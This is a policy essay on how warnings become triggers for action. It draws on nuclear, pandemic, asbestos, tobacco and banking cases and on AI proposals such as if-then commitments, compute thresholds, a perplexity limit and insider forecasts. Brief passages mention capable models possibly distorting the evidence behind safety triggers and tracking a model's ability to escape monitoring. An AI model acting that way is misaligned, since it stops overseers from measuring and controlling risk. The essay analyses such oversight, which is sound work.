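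Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling. There was no serious damage, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and the operators noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes.

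Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, realised that the same mistake could be disastrous in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that his warning, which could have prevented the accident, "fell between the cracks". In April 1978 an engineer at another power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority, sent Babcock & Wilcox a report that raised a similar concern. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never told its customers about the concern. It also had not told them that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times.

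These engineers had identified the mechanism, a warning sign (a rising water level with falling pressure) and an easy remedy, which was to leave the emergency pumps running. That is nearly everything a usable description of a failure needs, but the people in the control room never saw the engineers' work.

The operators at Three Mile Island had prepared for other accidents. The Kemeny Commission found that the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, which automatic equipment has to deal with in seconds. A small leak is much more likely, develops slowly, and depends much more on what the operators do. Companies applying for a licence had to analyse only single failures, so operators did not train for two at once. In the first few minutes of the accident, more than 100 alarms went off. Ranking failures by severity,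 as car makers now do, is usually sensible, but here the focus on the worst imaginable accident had drawn attention away from a smaller and more likely one.

Before 1979, plants sent the NRC reports of unusual events, but nobody there systematically looked for patterns in them. In July 1979 the NRC approved a new office to do this. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer who had waited nine months for an answer. The office was independent of the rest of the agency's staff, and the NRC (1998) later described its job as collecting and analysing operating data and passing the lessons back to the plants. The industry founded its own institute in December 1979 to share experience, and from 1984 a single NRC rule listed the events that every plant had to report.

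This system was much better than what came before, but it did not last in that form. The NRC dissolved the office, as it told plant owners in *Sources of Information Previously Published in the AEOD Annual Report* (1999). In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the warning in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up earlier experience of such leaks. The corrosion had begun years before, so closing the office probably wasn't the main cause, but people had again failed to learn from the reports they had.

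### Britain prepares for the wrong pandemic

For years the British government ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country, but it planned for influenza. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Officials planned around "reasonable worst-case scenarios". The 2019 risk assessment included one for pandemic influenza, with 820,000 deaths, and another for a new infectious disease, with 200. By June 2023 the official count of deaths involving Covid-19 was over 225,000, more than 1,100 times the estimate for a new disease. That estimate was based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease. A committee of experts had considered another outbreak on that scale likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department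 still used SARS as its only model, so the estimate of 200 deaths did not reflect the committee's uncertainty about larger outbreaks.

The risk assessments also repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it existed.

Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, was the largest recent test of the system. More than 950 people from government, the health service, prisons and local emergency groups took part. It began in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise tested how ministers and services would cope with overloaded hospitals, care homes and mortuaries. It concluded that the country's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

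The organisers started the exercise in week seven, so nobody could practise stopping the disease. This matched the government's general assumption that large numbers of infections were inevitable. No exercise in any of the UK's four nations had tested mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

Some of the planners had imagined something quite close to Covid-19. Eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had recently spread through South Korean hospitals. The scenario had 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and agreed on 12 actions. These included a MERS test that laboratories could scale up, a paper on the South Korean response, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department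 never assigned the actions to anyone, and Hallett found that it did not complete the paper or the work on quarantine.

Britain did not finish preparing for influenza either. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. The board responsible for them did not meet for a year from November 2018, partly because officials were busy preparing for a no-deal Brexit. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. Many of the unfinished tasks, such as finding extra capacity in social care, would have been useful whichever virus arrived.

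The focus on influenza was defensible because influenza was, and still is, the most predictable pandemic threat. Some of the work was also useful in 2020, when officials could adapt an emergency bill they had drafted for influenza. Ministers also argued that planning for leaving the EU had given them thousands of extra staff and a better knowledge of supply chains. South Korea had more laboratories and isolation beds, but it had built them after a real outbreak, which probably made the money easier to find than if its government had only had an exercise report.

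Hallett recommends that governments plan for a range of scenarios, which also matters for AI failures that nobody has described. More practically, she recommends that they publish the lessons of each exercise within three months and, within six months, a plan for who will do what. The association that represents local councils did not obtain the report on the Cygnus exercise until 2020, as a result of somebody else's lawsuit.

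### High scores for preparedness

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States came first and the UK second. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* points out that by June 2020 both were among the countries worst hit by Covid-19. Jamaica and Fiji, which the index had ranked among the least prepared, had virtually eliminated the disease. The index did not include Taiwan or Hong Kong, two of the best performers at that stage.

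Researchers then compared the scores with death rates across many countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reports that countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths per million people up to July 2020, the opposite of what was expected. The correlation was only 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index had failed.

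Defenders of the index reply that critics judged it too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK for longer. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). Deaths in the first months depended heavily on where infected travellers happened to arrive, so it makes sense to wait before judging the index. But a correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation between countries (0.55² ≈ 0.30), and vaccines had arrived by then, so the later figures may partly reflect access to vaccines. Goldschmidt's sample also leaves out the United States, whose results did most to discredit the index.

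In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for countries' age structures and unreported deaths. They found that better-prepared countries did have fewer excess deaths, although the United States did much worse than its score suggested. These adjustments are reasonable, because Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people and many poorer countries have outdated systems for counting deaths.

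The index probably measured laboratories, plans and staff fairly well, but did poorly at measuring whether leaders would use them promptly. Anyone who scores countries or companies on preparedness for AI failures will have the same difficulty, because a written plan is much easier to check than the willingness to follow it.

### Warnings that threatened an industry

Producers of asbestos, cigarettes and fossil fuels had a great deal to lose if people believed the warnings about their products, whereas Babcock & Wilcox had little to gain from keeping quiet about its valves.

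*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) recounts the history of asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Under a microscope its particles looked sharp and jagged. In 1906 a London doctor told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died of lung disease. The worker had said that ten others from his workroom were already dead. The government did not order a proper study until the late 1920s. The study found lung scarring in about a quarter of 363 workers, and Britain introduced dust controls in 1931. These covered only part of the industry, and inspectors rarely prosecuted anyone.

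Researchers firmly linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain did not ban the last common form, white asbestos, until 1999. The diseases often take decades to appear, so each generation of managers could believe that the dangerous conditions were in the past, though some knew they were not. In 1935 the president of an American asbestos company wrote to another executive, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." A Dutch study that the European agency cites estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of in 1993, it would have spared about 34,000 people.

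*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) discusses tobacco and fossil fuels as lessons for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a state bill on AI safety.

Beginning in 1950, several studies linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and from 1966 cigarette packets had to carry a mild one-line warning. The companies had lobbied for the mild version, and the federal rule stopped states from requiring anything stronger, such as the skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have put on every packet. The early, weak rule delayed better ones, much as the evidence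 dilemma predicts. In 1998 the largest companies settled with the states and agreed to pay at least $200 billion over 25 years.

In 1968 the oil industry's own consultants at the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Later, scientists at Exxon made projections of global warming, and a 2023 study found that 63 to 83 per cent of them were accurate. In public the company described such projections as uncertain. In 1980 a Stanford engineer told an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that favoured expanding fossil fuels and played down the danger.

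| Product | Early warning | First rule | Stronger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | Factory inspector's report, 1898 | Dust controls, 1931 | Ban on white asbestos, 1999 |
| Cigarettes in the United States | Studies of lung cancer, 1950 | Warning on packets, 1966 | Settlement with the states, 1998 |
| Fossil fuels worldwide | Report to the oil industry, 1968 | UN climate convention, 1992, without binding limits on emissions | National laws and the Paris Agreement of 2015, but global emissions reached a record in 2024 |

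Stronger action came 101 years after the first warning about asbestos and 48 years after the cigarette studies. The length of these gaps depends on what counts as effective action. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to 24 per cent in 1998, so publicity and rules had done some good before that year's tobacco settlement.

In these industries, some of the people best placed to foresee the harm did so, but their companies changed little about what they sold. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks, that outsiders should check it, and that the law should protect employees who speak up. This seems right, but secrecy explains only part of the delay. The main studies of smoking were public from 1950. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965, three years before the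 oil industry's report. Even with full disclosure, governments would have had to impose large costs on industries with many workers, customers and political allies. The claim that independent assessment could have changed the oil companies' incentives is plausible but speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies. Many AI developers have published dangers and thresholds that a cigarette maker would have hidden. But AI companies have a strong interest in how people interpret their private test results. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

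### A warning without an owner

Bommasani and colleagues also make a comparison with the early internet, where secrecy was not the problem. By the 1970s, academics were openly warning that computer systems were insecure. One 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. But engineers had designed the first networks for a small community whose members trusted one another, and nobody had the job of changing the design before the public began using them.

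In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he exposed remained. By the time of a government-sponsored study in 2002, so many companies and users depended on the network that its basic design was very hard to change.

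This is a good example of lock-in, though Bommasani and colleagues do not estimate what earlier security would have cost. The internet's open design also made it easy for new people and machines to join, and a more secure internet might have grown more slowly. Bommasani and colleagues' estimates of the damage are also hard to use, because they put the cost to the United States at "millions of dollars annually" but consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

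They contrast these cases with pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where they think regulation worked. Even seat belts took a while. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the industry's opposition. In 1984, 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Seat belts are also unusually easy to accept because the car works just as well with them, whereas an AI model that refuses questions about dangerous viruses will also refuse some questions from vaccine researchers.

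### What a warning needs

A duty to report would have made the most difference in the tobacco and oil industries, where companies could withhold damaging research. The duty needs to cover near misses as well as accidents, since nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse in 1977. For AI, it would also have to cover results from a company's internal tests.

Reports are of little use unless someone has to read and answer them. The Kemeny Commission complained of a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues but did not reach a decision. A simple remedy is to assign each serious warning to a named official with a deadline, and to require a written reason if the official decides to do nothing. Under this rule, someone would have had to decide what to do about the engineer's memo at Babcock & Wilcox and the 12 actions from Exercise Alice.

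That official also needs the authority, money and staff to act. Deane identified the danger of asbestos in 1898, but as a factory inspector she could not ban a product. The British pandemic board had the backing of ministers and a list of tasks, but then lost its staff to a more urgent problem. An AI regulator could easily lose its staff the same way when a new scandal breaks.

Finally, the plan must still be useful if a different failure happens. Britain prepared in detail for influenza, as the nuclear industry did for a large pipe break, and that detail may have made people overconfident.

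These conditions are plausible, but they come from cases that people study because they ended badly. To learn whether ignored warnings make disasters more likely, one would compare two rates:

P(ignored warning | disaster) / P(ignored warning | no disaster)

Suppose investigators find an unanswered safety memo at 90 per cent of the plants that have had a serious accident. If they would also find one at 90 per cent of the plants that have run safely, an unanswered memo is no evidence of higher risk. If they would find one at only 30 per cent of the safe plants, such memos are three times as common at plants that have had accidents, and finding one is cause for concern. Nobody has made this comparison for the cases here, though the European agency did later examine alleged false alarms, which are among the warnings that historians usually leave out.

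The nine stuck valves before Three Mile Island looked like warnings after the accident, but an engineer at the time could have taken them as evidence that operators can cope with a stuck valve.

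## How can a described failure be turned into a trigger for action?

Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox had decided in advance how many stuck valves would be too many, so engineers could find a reassuring explanation for each new one. A *trigger* is a condition, such as a crossed threshold or a reported incident, that sets off an action people have already agreed on. If the company had promised to warn all its customers after the second stuck valve, someone would still have had to keep count, but the warning wouldn't have had to wait for agreement on what the failures meant.

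### If-then commitments

The best-known design of this kind for AI is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and explained it in two papers in 2024. A commitment has four parts: a dangerous capability, a test for it, the safeguards it requires, and a deadline for having them ready.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the capability a *tripwire*. In the weapons example, the tripwire is the ability to stand in for an expert adviser. Karnofsky proposes criteria for choosing others. The capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, with a plausible account of how the model would cause harm. The damage should be very large, and he takes this to mean a real possibility of more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. If a cheap safeguard would remove the danger, companies should adopt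 it now.

These criteria exclude many real harms. A model that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky's six candidates are:

- advising an amateur on chemical or biological weapons
- helping a state build much worse ones
- making mass persuasion far cheaper
- greatly strengthening a state's cyber operations
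- finding or exploiting serious software flaws much faster
- automating research on AI itself

He offers the list as a sketch to provoke debate, without a detailed analysis of each danger.

Nobody can test the weapons tripwire directly, so Karnofsky orders the possible tests by difficulty. The easiest are written questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers them badly is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a good score doesn't mean the model is close to the tripwire. Harder tests use the practical problems that novices bring to a human expert during harmless laboratory work. The hardest is what he calls a *limit eval*, the most demanding test that anyone could run within a year or so. For this tripwire, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in practice, but no further test could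 establish that, and Karnofsky thinks the company should then act as though the capability may well be present.

The tests can be wrong in both directions. Karnofsky's earlier Carnegie Endowment article explains that testers may underestimate a model if they don't work hard enough to get its best performance, and overestimate it if it has memorised similar problems. His buffer, or margin for error, requires the company to act when the tests show that the tripwire is close.

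The safeguards need tests too. A *red team*, a group of specialists who try to defeat the safeguards, can check whether users can still get the dangerous advice. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have published guidelines on the security needed to protect a model's weights from different kinds of thief.

In an if-then commitment, the deadline for safeguards is the arrival of a capability rather than a date, because nobody knows when the capability will arrive. If the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, the company has to wait until they are. Without this requirement, the commitment would be little more than a statement of good intentions.

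Early company policies did not always specify all four parts. In 2024 Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards, but the company would decide case by case which safeguards applied to each level. OpenAI's framework referred to a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training. Two honest testers could easily disagree about whether a model met that description, which is why Karnofsky wants each tripwire to be specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.

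### Computing power, spending, tests and incidents

A tested capability is only one possible basis for a trigger. The ratings below are rough judgements, because nobody seems to have measured the alternatives side by side.

| Basis of the trigger | How early it fires | How easy it is to game | How often it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Fairly easy, because the definition is unsettled | Often, by covering harmless models and missing efficient ones |
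| Company spending | Usually long before a dangerous model exists | Fairly hard, if auditors check the accounts | Often, if officials treat it as a sign of danger |
| Tested capability | After some training, and ideally before release | Moderately easy | Often with cheap tests, less with demanding ones |
| Reported incidents | After something has gone wrong | Easy where reporting is voluntary | Seldom by false alarm, but it misses sudden disasters |
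| Forecast probability | Possibly months before the capability exists | Depends on access to complete records | Unknown for catastrophes |

Companies, and perhaps capable models, could distort the evidence behind any of these triggers, so all of them need outside auditors.

The computing power used to train a model is an attractive trigger because the developer can estimate it before the model exists. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research had linked this number to catastrophic risk. Supporters saw it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But in the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement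 learning (training by reward) and to spending more time on each question. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, even though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models to pass any such threshold within a few years, leaving regulators with too many models to supervise. By Anthropic's own account, this has not happened there. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A threshold meant for the successors of GPT-4 would therefore not have covered most of one leading company's new models two years later.

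Regulators would also have to decide what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total computing power should include failed runs, generating artificial training data, or a model's learning after release. These questions have several reasonable answers, and American states might choose different ones. Computing power still seems useful as a reason to look more closely at a model, which is roughly how the EU's AI Act uses it.

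Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer to regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. That would have covered about five to ten American firms in 2025. Regulators could then examine a firm's whole operation, including risks such as sabotage by staff, which they could not detect by measuring a single model. California's law of September 2025 combines the two approaches by reserving its strictest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

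A company that passes a spending threshold normally stays above it, whether or not its next model is dangerous. A regulator can therefore use spending to decide whom to watch, but needs something else to determine when the company must stop or add safeguards. A spending threshold would also miss a small firm that copied an efficient training method.

Incidents give much more direct evidence, but they come late. They work as triggers for harms like fraud, where each case does limited damage and defenders can adapt. A regulator should normally measure them relative to use. If reported frauds rise from 100 to 200 a month while use of the models triples, the rate of fraud has fallen by a third. A trigger based on the raw count would make the models look more dangerous, though total harm would still have doubled, which might itself justify action.

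### A speed limit based on perplexity

In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that nobody had found a technical property of models that worked better as a trigger than computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues for using it to compare companies' models. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements to start the process.

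A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in eight would lower the perplexity to 8, so lower scores are better. Pachocki thinks most advances in AI come from progress in this kind of prediction.

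Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman used the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal has a measure and the outline of a safeguard, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

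Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it measures only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

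His figures, as given in the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), illustrate this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit set between those two models would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses, despite a 22-point gap in capability.

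Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

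Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, share many of these doubts but still support the perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they argue that an imperfect limit would still slow development, and that companies could improve the standard later. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump if the limit were relaxed or broken, and anyone who stole the methods could use them sooner. They also think further training may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human.

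If they are right about that, a perplexity limit would miss the last of Karnofsky's six tripwires. Larsen and colleagues reply that this only makes the proposal incomplete. That is fair as long as governments and companies do not adopt it in place of something better. Perplexity looks most useful as an early sign that a much stronger model is coming, while tests of the finished model determine what its developer must do.

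### Forecasts made inside the companies

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), Yale economist Jason Abaluck proposes using forecasts of disaster as the trigger. He wants one that fires earlier than a capability test but measures danger more directly than computing power does. He argues that a capability may be a poor guide to danger, or may show up in a test only after a model has made a dangerous advance in something nobody measured.

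A government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasting programs, based on models from different developers. The programs would have read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. A probability above a set level would trigger a pause in frontier development and a thorough human audit. To protect trade secrets, the programs would run on sealed systems and output only probabilities and written explanations, and only the regulator could read the explanations.

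Abaluck wants forecasts to be as precise as betting-market contracts. Each forecast must specify five things, which he illustrates with an imagined future model.

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people. |
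| Time limit | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | People anywhere in the world |
| The model's role | The incident would not have happened without GPT-7, or access to it was a substantial contributing factor. |

Unlike many calls for a pause, the proposal has a clear rule for ending one. Work resumes once the forecast probability of disaster if work resumes has fallen for a fixed period. This gives companies a reason to develop safeguards during the pause, since better safeguards should lower the forecast.

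Abaluck does not specify how high the probability of disaster must be to trigger a pause. He says only that a risk of human extinction above 10 per cent within a year would require immediate action, and that a much lower figure could justify a shutdown. Setting a threshold is difficult partly because it depends on what the pause would achieve. Suppose a three-month pause costs $50 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The pause pays for itself if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. A forecast of 2 per cent is not enough to decide whether to pause, because the pause might remove most of that risk or merely postpone it by three months. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts comparing different responses would be more useful, but says they would depend heavily on the details of each response.

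Regulators would also need a rule for combining several risks. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be based on the highest of them. With ten independent risks at 0.4 per cent each, the highest is 0.4 per cent, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.996¹⁰, or about 3.9 per cent. A threshold of 1 per cent would therefore trigger a pause if regulators used the combined chance, but not if they used the highest single risk.

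The forecasts are hard to check. Abaluck would require the evaluators to show first that they can accurately predict frequent events, such as release dates, test scores and minor security incidents. In June 2026 he judged that the best models were still worse than proven superforecasters, so he would include superforecasters' predictions until the models caught up. A team of the best bots roughly tied with professionals in Metaculus's contest that summer, but there is no good evidence that skill on short-range questions carries over to predicting rare disasters. A successful trigger would also remove some of the evidence about its accuracy. If a high forecast leads the regulator to block GPT-7, the condition in the forecast is never met, so nobody finds out whether it was right.

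Outsiders have already had a limited form of the access that Abaluck wants. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study non-public evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could only partly check the conclusions. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company also plans to host outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Inside access is therefore feasible, at least with a willing company, but Abaluck's evaluators might often find that the records support very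 different probabilities.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If a share *p* of all models is dangerous, the share of alarms that are correct is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

Regulators who test 1,000 models, including modified versions, would get roughly these results:

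| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |

Nobody knows which row applies to frontier AI. As models become more capable, a larger share of them will probably be dangerous, so an alarm from a test whose alarms were almost all false one year might justify a much stronger response a few years later.

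More tests mean more false alarms. If a company ran one test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each of Karnofsky's six tripwires, and the errors were independent, a completely safe model would still set off at least one alarm 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). His buffer adds more, because it is meant to flag models that have not reached the tripwire. Accepting these false alarms is still sensible in a cheap first test, because missing a danger could do much more harm.

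A second test can make a flag much more reliable. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous and the first test flags 58 or 59 models, nine of them correctly. A second, equally accurate test of the flagged models, with independent errors, would flag about eight of the dangerous ones and two or three of the safe ones. About 77 per cent of the models flagged by both tests would be dangerous, compared with 15 per cent of those flagged by the first. The improvement would be much smaller if both tests had the same weakness, such as questions that the models had already seen in training.

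The first response to an alarm should therefore usually be cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a one in ten chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. After the first alarm, the model has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the expected loss from releasing it is about $150 million. That easily justifies a two-week delay costing $20 million, but not a year's ban costing $2 billion. After a second alarm, the expected loss rises to about $770 million, which could justify months of work on safeguards.

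This suggests using Karnofsky's tests in stages. A bad result on a cheap test would delay the release and trigger a limit eval, and only a bad result on the limit eval would require the expensive safeguards or a long pause. The delay gives some protection because outsiders cannot misuse an unreleased model. It protects much less if the danger comes from theft or from the company's own use of the model, so an alarm about either should also lead to tighter security or restrictions on internal use while the limit eval runs.

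A model that passes the second test could still be dangerous. In the same example, about 48 models would fail the first test and pass the second, and roughly one of them would be dangerous. Each would have about a 1.9 per cent chance of being dangerous, nearly twice the chance for an untested model. A regulator could reasonably allow these models to go on sale, but should monitor them more closely and be wary of letting companies publish the weights, since nobody could recall them once published.

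## What has happened when preset thresholds were reached?

AI companies have had thresholds for only a few years, but American bank regulators have worked with them since 1991. Congress introduced them after the savings and loan crisis, when regulators had let many insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover. More than 1,000 of these lenders failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. The new rule, *prompt corrective action*, took away much of the regulators' freedom to wait. According to CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, it required them to identify capital shortages and deal with them promptly, to limit losses to the deposit insurance fund.

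### Bank capital

Capital is roughly what a bank would have left for its owners after paying its debts, so it is the bank's cushion against losses. The main ratio during the financial crisis of 2007–2009 compared capital with assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The law sorted banks into five categories.

| Category | Capital ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
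| Adequately capitalised | 8% to under 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers. |
| Undercapitalised | 6% to under 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth. |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Regulators must go further, for example by ordering it to raise capital or replace its directors. |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity (a stricter measure) of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must normally close the bank or take control of it within 90 days. |

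Regulators checked other ratios too, and a bank that fell short on any of them dropped into the lower category.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results in 2011. Use of the rule had grown tenfold since 2008, but it had not prevented heavy losses. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, as a share of the banks' assets, as those from banks that failed without going through the process.

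The trigger fired late because capital is one of the last things to fall at a troubled bank. Suppose a bank values its loans at $100 million and owes its depositors $92 million, so its capital is $8 million, or 8 per cent. If borrowers will never repay a tenth of the loans, the bank is already insolvent by $2 million, but its accounts will show capital of 8 per cent until it writes the loans down. The GAO found that measures of bad loans and ready cash helped to predict failures, and recommended that regulators consider triggers based on unsafe banking practices. Regulators already had discretion to act earlier, but had used it inconsistently.

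The GAO's figures for failed banks probably make the rule look less effective than it was, because they leave out any bank that avoided failure by raising capital to stay out of a lower category. Regulators told the GAO that the thresholds encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

Regulators also helped one bank avoid crossing a threshold. In May 2008 the California lender IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company. Its regulator let the bank count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac "well capitalised" on paper, so it could take brokered deposits without permission. The bank failed in July, which cost the insurance fund an estimated $11 billion. The Treasury's inspector general uncovered the backdating that December.

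Capital ratios could still miss serious problems after the financial crisis. Silicon Valley Bank was officially well capitalised before it collapsed in March 2023, because its ratio left out large losses on bonds the bank had not yet sold. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, but none automatically required strong action. The GAO later asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on something other than capital.

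### Anthropic's first thresholds

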